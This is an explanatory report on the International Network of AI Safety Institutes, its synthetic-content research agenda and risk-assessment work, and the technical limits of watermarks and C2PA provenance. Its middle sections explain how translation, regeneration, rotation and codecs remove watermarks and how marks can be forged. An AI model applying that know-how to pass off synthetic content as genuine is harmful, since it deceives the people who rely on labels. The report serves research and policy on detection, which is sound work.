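# Synthetic content and risk assessment in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

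## What did the AI safety institutes set out to do in San Francisco?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a forum where government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI compare methods, test models together and coordinate research. It launched in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as first chair. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

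*U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024), a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American institute, announced three subjects for the meeting: synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and the assessment of risks from advanced AI systems. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. The members use "advanced AI systems" as an umbrella term for what governments have variously called frontier AI, dual-use foundation models, general-purpose AI models and advanced generative AI, which mean much the same thing.

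### The institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded research body where a government's own technical staff examine the most capable AI models. They research safety, test models (often before release, with the developer's cooperation) and write guidance. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024.

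The institutes were small and very new. Shortly before the meeting, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson surveyed them in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They put the typical annual budget at around $10 million, with the UK's at about £50 million, and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30 people. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute. The EU sent its AI Office, which was part of the European Commission and the only member body with a regulatory role.

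Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the meeting that the American institute "is not a regulator" (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, 2024). In the same speech she argued that nobody should release an AI system that governments cannot certify as safe, but her institute could not have held a company to that standard. It could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release only because the companies had voluntarily agreed.

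The plan for a network dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. In the UK Government's text of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition" to develop one, without saying what it would do or when they would set it up. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but took part in San Francisco only through the EU. Kenya had not signed the statement but joined the network in September.

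The members filled in some of the purpose with a mission statement, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued on the second day of the meeting. It has four priorities:

- Research: to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems with the scientific community, and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: to work towards common best practices, possibly through joint tests and the exchange of results from national ones.
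- Guidance: to find shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test.
- Inclusion: to share information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

Each begins with "we plan", and the drafters attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to every one of the four.

The Network has no power to bind its members. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body itself. It had no secretariat, so the UK and US institutes did most of the organising, and it had no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions. It also lacked the power over AI companies that the US and UK governments have over firms in their own jurisdictions.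 In the Network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), members "retain flexibility" to assess risks and weigh them against benefits in their own way, and they describe the Network's *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) as "not binding on Network members". The results of the San Francisco meeting would therefore matter only as far as institutes, funders, companies or legislators chose to use them.

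### Three tracks

The participants, who included government experts, AI developers, academics and civil society groups, split their work into three tracks, one for each subject. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) explains the purpose of each track most fully.

In the testing track, the members discussed a pilot that experts from the US, UK and Singaporean institutes had led on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The pilot tested general academic knowledge, a form of hallucination, and performance across languages. The members wanted to learn how small differences in method change results, and to develop a broader joint exercise before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025.

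The other two tracks each produced a document. Australia and Canada co-led the research agenda on synthetic content, which was only an outline in November 2024. The Network published the full version on 14 July 2025. The EU AI Office and the UK coordinated the joint statement on risk assessment, which the members endorsed at the meeting.

### Why synthetic content

The push for this topic seems to have come largely from the host. On 17 October 2024, a month before the meeting, the U.S. AI Safety Institute issued a call to action, *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* (2024). The institute took its definition of synthetic content from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and noted that such content is not harmful in itself. It identified two kinds of harm. The first is to particular people, through AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fraud, impersonation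 or copyright violation. The second is more diffuse, because once convincing fakes are common, people have less reason to trust anything they see or hear.

In its call, the institute listed existing techniques and their shortcomings, such as watermarks that do not survive tampering and security gaps in systems for authenticating content. It also asked for social science research on how synthetic content affects trust and on what happens when people use generative AI in education, counselling or caregiving. It asked public and private funders to pay for such work, and by the time the San Francisco meeting opened, governments and philanthropies had announced commitments of more than $11 million.

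Doing this internationally made practical sense because content moves between devices, file formats and platforms. A mark that one company's software adds is of little use if the next platform strips it out or cannot read it. In the agenda, the Network treats this kind of interoperability as an unsolved problem.

Much of the track concerned ways of telling synthetic content from other content, and these fall into three families:

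- A watermark is information that someone embeds in the content itself, in the pixels of an image for example, so that it is hard to remove and software can detect it later. It normally depends on the maker of the AI model choosing to put it there.
- Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that shows who or what made it and how people have edited it since, often with a cryptographic signature to expose tampering. The best-known specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).
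- Content-based detection needs neither a watermark nor a record. Software looks for traces in the content, such as statistical regularities in a text or odd features in an image, and typically returns a probability.

In the agenda, "digital content transparency techniques" are methods that give people access to the origin or history of content. They help with deception but do much less about abusive imagery, which harms the person depicted even when every viewer knows it is fake. The track therefore also covered safeguards inside AI models and systems, meant to stop them from producing such material.

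### Why risk assessment

The risk assessment track had a longer diplomatic history. Over the preceding year, governments had several times promised to assess the risks of advanced AI or urged companies to do so, each time without specifying how.

The G7 countries acted first, agreeing on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Under this voluntary guidance, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. CSIS criticized the code for offering little detail on how to do so, and thought the Network could help because the institutes had the technical staff to turn the diplomats' principles into guidance a developer could follow.

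Days later, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries including the US and China joined the EU in signing a declaration on AI safety. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI* (2023), they set out to build a scientific understanding of the risks they share and to develop policies in response, including suitable evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing.

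The Seoul summit brought more specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish by the Paris summit safety frameworks explaining those thresholds. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that a day later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals ready for discussion before Paris. They were concerned about models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight.

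An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A risk assessment, which people often confuse with an evaluation, is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. Evaluations are one kind of evidence for that judgement.

Suppose testers find that a model answers difficult questions about cultivating viruses better than most trained biologists. Even if this evaluation result is sound, it isn't enough to determine how dangerous the model is. Someone assessing the risk also has to ask who can get access to the model, whether its safeguards hold up, what materials and practical skills an attacker would still lack, and how many people an attack could hurt. They then have to compare the estimated risk with a risk tolerance, a level set in advance above which specified measures, such as delaying the release, must be taken.

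The companies' commitments in Seoul reflect this distinction. The companies promised to consider evaluation results alongside the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the mitigations work. Adan and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows how well test results carry over to the real world. An institute could therefore become very good at testing and still be unable to tell its government how serious the risks are.

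The last step in the example, the comparison with a tolerance, differs from the others because how much risk is acceptable is a question of values. Adan and colleagues advised the Network to leave that question alone for this reason, but the governments in Seoul had promised to work on shared thresholds. The members' joint statement from San Francisco describes six qualities of a good risk assessment and lets each member decide what level of risk to accept.

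The EU had another reason to take the lead on this text. Its AI Act required the AI Office to produce codes of practice by 2 May 2025 on how companies that make the most powerful models should identify, assess and manage systemic risks. CSIS thought the office might draw on the Network's work if it matured in time, and argued that this alone was a good reason for the United States to take part, since almost all of those companies were American.

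### What the members hoped to have ready by Paris

The members hoped to agree on principles for mitigating the risks of synthetic content, including best practices, that they could present as a common view at the AI Action Summit in Paris, less than three months away. On risk assessment, NIST spoke of a roadmap for aligning the members' approaches. The European Commission described more modest goals. It expected input from the meeting to refine the work on synthetic content before the discussions in Paris, and it expected the risk assessment track to consider how to advance its own work in the meantime.

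CSIS had advised the members to pick a few projects they could finish, beginning with a research agenda for the Network's technical work and guidance, and a detailed statement of its goals and how it would pursue them. It said common testing methods could come later. In San Francisco, the members followed part of this advice. They produced a mission statement, but it set no deadlines and did not divide the work among them, and the research agenda they outlined covered only synthetic content.

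Adan and colleagues favoured a different set of priorities: evaluations, information sharing between institutes, and standards, especially some agreement on what a company's safety framework should contain. They did not include synthetic content, although they noted that NIST considered ways of showing the origin of digital content urgent and ready for standardisation. They also thought the San Francisco meeting should settle how institutes would share information and make the Network's central coordination more formal. The members left governance, structure and the frequency of meetings for discussion at the event.

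Paris was also an awkward place for a deadline because the summits, which had begun at Bletchley as meetings about safety, were steadily turning towards adoption and innovation, as CSIS observed. Safety would reportedly be one of five topics on the French agenda.

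## What does the research agenda on synthetic content ask, and who supports it?

The full agenda came out eight months after the San Francisco meeting and five months after the Paris summit. Australia and Canada published nearly identical versions of it. In it, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes how synthetic content causes harm, reviews the remedies, and lists fifteen topics it wants studied further.

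### The harms and the state of the remedies

The members describe three main ways in which synthetic content causes harm:

- Harmful content. Their examples are child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of people who did not agree to them.
- Fraud, impersonation and deception. Content that convincingly imitates a real person or organisation can help someone steal money, damage a reputation or exploit a well-known face.
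- Loss of trust and autonomy. This is the diffuse harm that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had described in its call for research.

The members report broad agreement that abusive imagery is unacceptable. They point to principles that Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, drew up with AI companies and others. The principles cover model training, safeguards around release, and the spread of abusive material afterwards. The members still want to know how readily models produce such material, and they think the safeguards need to work better.

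The members are less confident about ways of showing where content came from. Some techniques are promising but not widely used, others are not yet reliable, and none on its own protects people from synthetic content they mistake for real. Industry and researchers also disagree about how well particular techniques work. The members cite research showing that attackers can defeat even the strongest watermarks, but they also cite researchers who think watermarks can reduce harm at scale by catching less sophisticated adversaries. Both positions can be true, because a watermark that a determined attacker can remove will still identify content from the many people who never try to remove it.

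### Fifteen topics in four areas

The members do not match their research areas to the harms, but the fit is fairly clear:

| Research area | Topics | Main harm addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards inside AI models and systems | Preventing abusive imagery; safeguards that survive fine-tuning; safeguards for combined text, images and other inputs | Harmful content |
| Evaluating current transparency techniques | Mapping standards and their weak points; benchmarks for removing and forging watermarks; realistic tests of all techniques | Fraud and deception |
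| Spread and effects on society | Public trust; how people use and understand labels; effects outside the Global North; authenticating real content | Loss of trust and autonomy |
| Advancing transparency techniques | Text watermarks that survive translation; better detectors; detection from wider signals; people working with detectors; new techniques | Fraud and deception, and indirectly loss of trust |

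The work on safeguards covers measures that apply before an image is generated. Companies do much of this work now, and the members want independent academics to do more. One method they mention is "concept erasing", retraining a model so that it stops producing one kind of image, here sexual images, while the rest of its output stays good. They also want benchmarks for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job, because even small and apparently harmless amounts of it can weaken safeguards. A related problem is how to check whether someone has secretly removed a model's safeguards. Models that accept several kinds of input are also harder to safeguard, because a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can together produce a harmful result.

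The members want existing transparency techniques tested for security, reliability, privacy and accessibility. These goals can conflict. For example, a watermark that is hard to remove may let others track people whose personal information it contains without their consent. Metadata may be worse for privacy because it usually holds more information about the creator and the edits. The members also want research on how C2PA's specification and its lesser-known alternatives behave as files move between devices and platforms, because weaknesses often appear only then.

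Many of the questions about society concern the remedies themselves. They include who should see information about a file's origin, when people should be able to opt out, how much AI editing turns a real photograph into an AI-generated one, and whether someone could use a labelling system to discredit genuine content. The members also worry that some measures could deepen digital divides, and they say researchers know too little about the effects on media outside the Global North.

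The last area is improving the techniques. Existing text watermarks disappear when someone translates the text. Early research that the members cite suggests that detectors are more likely to flag English essays as AI-generated when second-language learners wrote them. The members suggest combining analysis of the content with information about accounts and patterns of posting. They also want studies of how fact-checkers and journalists use detectors, citing a rapid-response group that the human rights organisation WITNESS runs.

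The agenda addresses fraud less well than the other harms. It has no area devoted to fraud, and most of the relevant topics concern marking or detecting content in general. Those methods may help with a fake video on a social network, but a cloned voice on the telephone can reach its victim without passing through a platform that would show a label.

### How the agenda grew out of the 2024 outline

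The Network does not appear to have published the outline that its members discussed in San Francisco, but NIST's fact sheet summarizes it. The summary lists three priority topics, all of which became areas of the full agenda: the security and robustness of current transparency techniques, new techniques, and safeguards in models.

The summary in the 2024 fact sheet had no separate area for effects on society and only encouraged "social scientific and humanistic assessments" alongside the technical work. The full agenda gives these effects their own area with four topics, which is the largest change between the two versions. The members say that they gathered input from outside experts at the meeting, but they don't say who argued for this addition.

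The 2024 summary also called for safeguards against both the generation and the distribution of harmful content, but the full agenda's topics on safeguards narrow this to generation. No topic deals specifically with finding and removing abusive images once people are sharing them, although the principles from Thorn and its partners cover that stage.

The October call for research is the closest thing to a longer text from 2024, but it was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's document, not the Network's. The call covers several subjects that the agenda does not, including copyright violation, the use of generative AI in counselling and caregiving, and ways for people to prove online that they are human.

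### NIST's companion report

The US institute released NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024), a technical survey, on the day the San Francisco meeting opened. The members later drew on it for some of the agenda's definitions, including those of watermarking and content authentication. The 2023 executive order had called for the survey, whose recommendations are voluntary.

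NIST follows synthetic content from creation through publication to consumption. It surveys watermarks, metadata and detection, and explains how they can support each other. For example, a publisher might embed a hidden watermark that is likely to survive as an image is shared, and also attach signed metadata that gives more detail if it arrives intact. Further chapters cover testing these techniques and preventing abusive imagery. To prevent such imagery, NIST considers filters on training data, prompts and outputs, and databases of digital fingerprints that help platforms recognise known images.

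NIST warns that researchers have not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most may be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. It adds that transparency can create a false sense of trust, because a genuine photograph with a valid record can still mislead when someone takes it out of context. For uses that need high accuracy, such as election security, it recommends several layers of defence. It also warns that synthetic images, voices or video can fool biometric systems that verify identity, a danger the members left out of their agenda.

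NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and invited comments until 2 June. NIST's list of commenters includes C2PA, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute. The civil society groups mostly accepted the technical survey and asked for more coverage of the people and institutions around it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) is the most detailed of these responses. CDT, an American civil liberties group, called the draft thorough but made three main requests:

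- A process for coordination. No single company can make labelling work across the internet, so NIST should describe how developers, platforms, researchers and users could work on it together. Without coordination, CDT feared, errors would multiply as more platforms adopted the tools.
- Access for researchers. The draft called for more research at least eight times without saying who should provide the data. CDT wanted NIST to say that AI developers and social media platforms should give independent researchers access.
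- Separate treatment of CSAM and NCII. Whether an adult consented to a sexual image is usually impossible to tell from the image. A filter that tries to guess could therefore block lawful material, and stripping all sexual content from training data could damage medical and educational uses.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) focused on personal data. Records of origin can reveal a creator's location or identity to people they never meant to share it with, and it is unclear how such records fit with people's right to delete their data. The group asked NIST to explore privacy-enhancing technologies and to coordinate with other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which was working on a rule against impersonation. It also wanted recommendations flexible enough to cover new settings such as virtual reality, where impersonation may be more convincing. The World Privacy Forum's *WPF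 advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance* also raised the personal traces left in metadata and asked for guidance on biometric data.

Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that brings together companies, media organisations and academics, wanted NIST to distinguish consistently between indirect disclosure, such as a hidden watermark, and direct disclosure, such as a visible label. The distinction matters because a hidden signal informs the public only if someone turns it into a notice that people understand. The group also proposed comparing labels with other sources of context, such as community notes, and measuring how often false provenance signals occur in practice.

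NIST says the final version reflects this feedback, but it still covers CSAM and NCII in one chapter. The Network's agenda comes closer to some of the requests because it includes questions about privacy and how people interpret labels, but it does not meet CDT's request for data access. The members want more independent research on safeguards but do not ask companies to give those researchers access to their models or data.

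The report is still available. NIST lists it under Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024) and updated the entry on 9 February 2026. As of 30 March 2026, the entry had no withdrawal notice.

### Nine supporters out of ten

The agenda lists nine of the ten founding members as supporters. The United States is the only founding member not listed, although its institute had promoted the subject and released the technical survey.

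Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among the members whose representatives met in Vancouver in July 2025, where Australia and Canada presented the agenda. Kenya is on the list of supporters but not on the department's list of those present. The United States also still had a leading role in the Network. Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, reported that the UK would take over the leadership from it after November. Neither the agenda nor the Australian account explains why the United States is not a supporter, and no member appears to have given a reason in public.

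Supporting the agenda commits the other nine to very little. It is not binding, and they say only that they will refer to it when considering their plans and priorities. The topics are unranked, and all are headed "potential". The agenda has no budget or deadlines, assigns no topic to any member, and sets no measure of success. Canada's formal edition of the agenda has a notice, probably boilerplate, saying that external sources provided the text and that the government is not responsible for its accuracy.

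### Whether so broad an agenda can steer research

The members wanted the agenda to encourage research and funding as well as to frame their own cooperation. There is some reason to think it can encourage funding. According to NIST, funders made their November 2024 commitments in response to the outline. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies support, also issued a request for proposals on synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But the November commitments came eight months before the full text, so they are not evidence that its fifteen topics influenced anyone.

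The full text is probably most useful for drawing attention to research that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as work on detectors that wrongly flag second-language writers' text as AI-generated, or on the effects of labelling media in poorer countries. An academic applying for a grant on either subject can now cite nine governments and government bodies that consider it important.

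The agenda is much less helpful to a funder who can pay for only one project. It covers most of the field, from watermarking algorithms to public trust across the world, so almost any sensible proposal would fit. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues had suggested stricter criteria, under which the Network should choose work that is urgent, suits the institutes' technical skills, and benefits from international collaboration. Testing detectors and watermarks across languages would easily meet these criteria, since the members speak many languages between them. A new method for erasing concepts from an image model might be just as valuable, but one good laboratory could develop it alone.

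The members could also have set targets for some topics fairly easily. For example, they could have set a deadline for developing a text watermark that survives translation between their main languages. Without such targets, readers can check whether research on a topic has appeared, but they have no agreed way to judge whether it was enough.

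## Can synthetic content be marked, traced and detected reliably?

A text watermark that survives translation is a good first goal, because researchers have measured the problem closely and can explain mathematically why it is hard.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it typically has a vocabulary of 50,000 of them or more. At each step it gives every token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in these choices:

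1. Before each new token, software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a small fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token from the adjusted probabilities.

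The bonus often leads the model to choose a green word when several words would fit. It has almost no effect when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", which protects the quality of the text. A reader notices no pattern, but green tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. Suppose a text has T tokens, of which g are green. An author who knows nothing of the key will use about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

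z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

An unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 has an expected count of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If a text of that length has 130 green tokens, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text exceeds only about 3 times in 100,000. At this length, 129 green tokens are enough to exceed it.

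The researchers tested the detector on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, generated with a small open model. The passages had 159.5 green tokens on average, a z-score of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were highly predictable texts, such as passages the model had memorised from human writing. When the researchers set aside the most predictable quarter, the detector caught all 375 of the rest.

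For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length, T. A text with 65% green tokens has a z of 4.2 at 200 tokens but only 2.1 at 50, so a weak mark that is easy to detect in an essay can be undetectable in a short post.

Light editing does little damage to the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider someone who knows the lists exactly and changes 200 tokens in a fully marked text of 1,000. Each change can spoil two tokens, the new one and the one after it, whose list depends on it. Even if every change does so, 600 green tokens remain, which gives a z of about 6.3, still far above the threshold.

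### Why translation erases it

A translator, human or machine, chooses words without knowing the key, so each token in the translation is green with probability γ, whatever the original contained. For a 200-token translation with γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens is 100, so g − γT and z are both about 0. The lists also change because they depend on the preceding tokens, which are now different.

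*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the study that the Network's members cite on this point, measured how translation affects text watermarks. The researchers had two language models answer 500 English prompts under three watermarking schemes, then translated the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Watermark strength typically changed by more than 80%, and strength before translation hardly predicted strength afterwards, with correlations mostly below 0.3. French and German gave no consistent advantage over Chinese and Japanese, despite being far more similar to English.

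They also tested a deliberate version, in which someone uses a second language to remove the mark but still ends up with English text. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a marked text gets a higher score than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUCs for the three schemes fell to between 0.54 and 0.67, with no loss of text quality.

Their remedy, X-SIR, puts words with the same meaning on the same list, so "house" and its French equivalent "maison" are either both green or both red. It also tries to assign similar lists to equivalent contexts in different languages. X-SIR raised the AUC by 0.22 on average in Chinese and Japanese. It helped less in French and German, which the model's vocabulary covered less well, and He and colleagues say it does not solve the problem.

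Later work has mostly confirmed that caution. Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, extended X-SIR to 17 languages and tested it on translations of marked English text. Its AUC averaged 0.79 for languages with plentiful training data, such as French and Spanish, and 0.69 for those with little, such as Bengali and Ukrainian. For Tamil it was 0.56, little better than guessing. They traced the failure to how models divide text into tokens. X-SIR can match words across languages only if each word is a single token, but models break most words into fragments in languages with less training data. Hebrew was the most extreme case, with only 0.13% of the words in the dictionary existing as single tokens.

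Mohamed and Gubri's method, STEAM, changes the detector rather than the watermark. It translates a suspect text into up to 20 of 133 candidate languages, tests each version and keeps the highest score. If the text began as marked English, translating it back into English restores enough of the original wording for an excess of green tokens to reappear. The AUC was at least 0.967 in all 17 languages, and it remained high when the detector used a different translation service from the one used to evade it.

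STEAM's results are less impressive at a practical threshold. With 1% of unmarked texts wrongly flagged, it detected between 46% of marked texts (after translation into Korean) and 66% (Persian). The AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones too lenient to justify accusing anyone. A second translation step lowered the average AUC to 0.88, and the method does not deal with paraphrasing. STEAM is still real progress on the agenda's question, although it recovers the mark after translation, and the original goal was a mark that survives translation. The problem also affects widely used products. Mohamed and Gubri cite research showing that SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content, becomes hard to detect in text after translation.

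Text in languages other than English can also be harder to watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote Wikipedia paragraphs to add a watermark. The strongly watermarked versions lost more of the original meaning in Spanish, French and Russian than in English. The model had learned mostly from English, which may explain the gap, but the software that scored similarity of meaning may also be less accurate in the other languages. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) argues that testing only in English can hide problems caused by word structure and script.

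### Images

Most image watermarks hide a string of bits in the picture. The detector reads the bits back and counts how many match the expected string, much as the text detector counts green tokens. The members asked for better benchmarks of how people remove, tamper with and forge such marks. One such benchmark, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), has since tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration, using 1,000 source images from each of two collections and processing more than 2.8 million images in all. It reports detection at a setting where only 1 unmarked image in 10,000 triggers a false alarm.

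No watermark withstood every alteration. Many modern ones held up well under moderate compression, blurring, brightness changes and small crops. Rotating the image by anything other than a right angle defeated many otherwise robust marks, because the detector checks particular places for the signal and rotation moves it elsewhere. A few designs include an extra signal that helps the detector realign the image.

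The worst damage came from regeneration, in which an AI model redraws the picture. The result looks similar, but new pixels replace most of the old ones and the mark is lost with them. Twenty-six of the watermarks are added by software to a finished image, and these were especially vulnerable. The other six are built into the generation process, most of them by setting a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The best of the six remained much easier to detect after regeneration, with a negligible loss of image quality.

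That makes built-in marks the better choice for AI companies that control their own generators. But they can't mark a photograph, and someone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can usually skip the marking step.

Robustness also trades off against invisibility. StegaStamp was the most robust of the marks added afterwards, but it altered the image more than its competitors. A robustness figure also means little without its false alarm rate. Across all the alterations, detectors caught an older watermark called HiDDeN 82% of the time when they could wrongly flag one unmarked image in ten, but only 1% of the time when the limit was one in 100 million. A platform that checks billions of images needs a limit close to the stricter one.

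Abud and colleagues also added a second watermark to images that already had one. When both watermarks came from the same method, the second usually erased the first, unless the method used a key and the two keys differed. Watermarks from different methods mostly coexisted. The members had also asked whether a watermark could record later edits. Given these results, an image might carry one watermark for its origin and another for tracking, although each addition slightly degrades the image.

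### Video and sound

Forgery means putting a mark on content that should not have one, for example to make a genuine video look AI-generated. In *VideoMarkBench*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested both removal and forgery on video. They applied four watermarks to 1,350 clips from three generators (Stable Video Diffusion, Sora and Hunyuan Video), used real YouTube clips for comparison, and tried 12 kinds of alteration.

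On untouched videos the detectors made almost no mistakes. After that, the results depended on what the attacker could see:

- With full access to the detector's inner workings, attackers could both remove and forge all the kinds of marks they were able to test.
- With only the ability to submit videos and see the result, they could still remove marks given enough attempts, but forgery was much harder.
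- With no access to the detector at all, some common edits were enough to remove a mark, while forgery mostly failed.

The Network's members want journalists and the public, as well as platforms, to be able to check where content came from, but opening a detector to everyone also lets attackers test whether their changes evade it. An operator can limit queries or return a yes or no instead of a score, although each restriction also makes the tool less useful to honest users.

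Reading the one built-in video mark in the study took about 11 seconds per clip, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StegaStamp. The built-in approach that looks best for images may therefore require a lot of computing time on a platform that has to screen every upload.

Much of the recent work on audio concerns neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress speech into a compact code and then synthesise it again. Watermarks are designed to be inaudible, so a codec that keeps only what listeners can hear tends to discard them. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that established watermarks such as AudioSeal hold up well under ordinary audio processing but degrade severely under neural codecs. Speed changes caused problems for every method tested because they shift the watermark away from the times at which the detector expects it.

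*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that after four passes through a codec called EnCodec, detection of the AudioSeal watermark fell to 11.2%, and another established watermark, WavMark, could not be detected at all. Detection of DeltaMark, the paper's new method, stayed at 89.3%. DeltaMark places the signal in the kind of compressed representation that codecs themselves use. A version trained without EnCodec still reached 87.0%, which suggests that much of the method's robustness comes from its design.

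However, detecting a mark is easier than reading it. DeltaMark scored only 24.6% for recovering the full message after those four passes. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, found a similar difficulty with a 32-bit message. Training with the codec in mind raised the share of correct bits from 78.8% to as much as 97.1%, but somewhat reduced sound quality. Even then, if errors fall independently, all 32 bits would be correct only about 39% of the time. Error-correcting codes can help, but they take up space in an already short message. A mark may therefore show that a recording is synthetic without showing who made it.

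The people reporting on the new audio methods also developed them and chose the tests. An independent comparison on the scale of the image benchmark would be better evidence.

### Can any watermark be strong?

*Impossibility of strong watermarking for generative models* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2024), which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes cites in its agenda, argues that even a watermark that passed all of these tests would fail against a capable attacker. The paper defines a strong watermark as one that such an attacker cannot remove without spoiling the content.

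The argument assumes that the attacker can tell whether an altered version is still good, and can make small random changes that often leave it good. If they keep making changes and discard the bad ones, the content moves randomly among all the good versions. Only a tiny fraction of those versions can carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would constantly flag unmarked content. After enough changes, the content will almost certainly no longer carry the mark. The attacker does not need to have the key or know how the watermark works.

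A better-designed mark doesn't solve this problem, so the dispute is about whether the attack's assumptions hold. One is that small changes can reach most of the acceptable versions, which is plausible for an essay or a picture of a landscape but less so for a short factual answer. The other is that the attacker will think the result is worth the effort, which may not be true. But both assumptions become easier to satisfy as AI models get better at judging and editing content, so the attack will probably become more practical over time.

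The usual reply is that most people will never try to remove a mark, and the members cite Knott and colleagues (2023), among others, in support. This seems right for many uses. A mark that an expert could remove can still help a university find essays pasted straight from a chatbot, or help a developer keep AI-generated text out of training data.

The experiments weaken the reply in one respect, though, because people may remove a watermark without knowing it was there when they translate a text, straighten a crooked picture or send a voice recording through an app with a neural codec. To be useful in practice, a watermark therefore has to survive what ordinary people and software do to content every day. Modern image marks do so fairly well, but text marks don't survive translation.

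If a mark is hard to forge, finding it is strong evidence that content came from a particular system. The lack of a mark is very weak evidence that content is genuine, because the content may come from a system that doesn't add marks, or someone may have removed the mark.

### What a C2PA record proves

Provenance metadata avoids the problem of hiding a signal, because the record sits openly alongside the content. Besides C2PA's specification, the members list SEAL, an open-source alternative, the Numbers protocol, which adds a blockchain to C2PA, and the ISCC standard for identifying content by its digital fingerprint. A C2PA record works roughly as follows:

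1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes down statements about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved. C2PA calls these assertions.
2. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the content, a short string that changes completely if even one pixel does.
3. It gathers references to the assertions and the hash into a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate, which works like the ones that identify secure websites, links that key to a company or other organisation.
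5. When someone edits the file with compatible software, the program adds a new signed record that refers back to the earlier one, so that a history builds up.

To verify the record, a viewer's software checks that the signature matches the claim, that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts, and that a new hash of the file matches the recorded one. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the hashes differ and the check fails.

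A successful check proves that a particular signer made these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. Someone with a stolen key or a dishonestly obtained certificate can sign a false history, and a camera will validly sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. The members warn that people could assert false or spoofed provenance in this way. They also say that adapting the web's certificate system to media and preserving the edits that different people make are unsolved problems.

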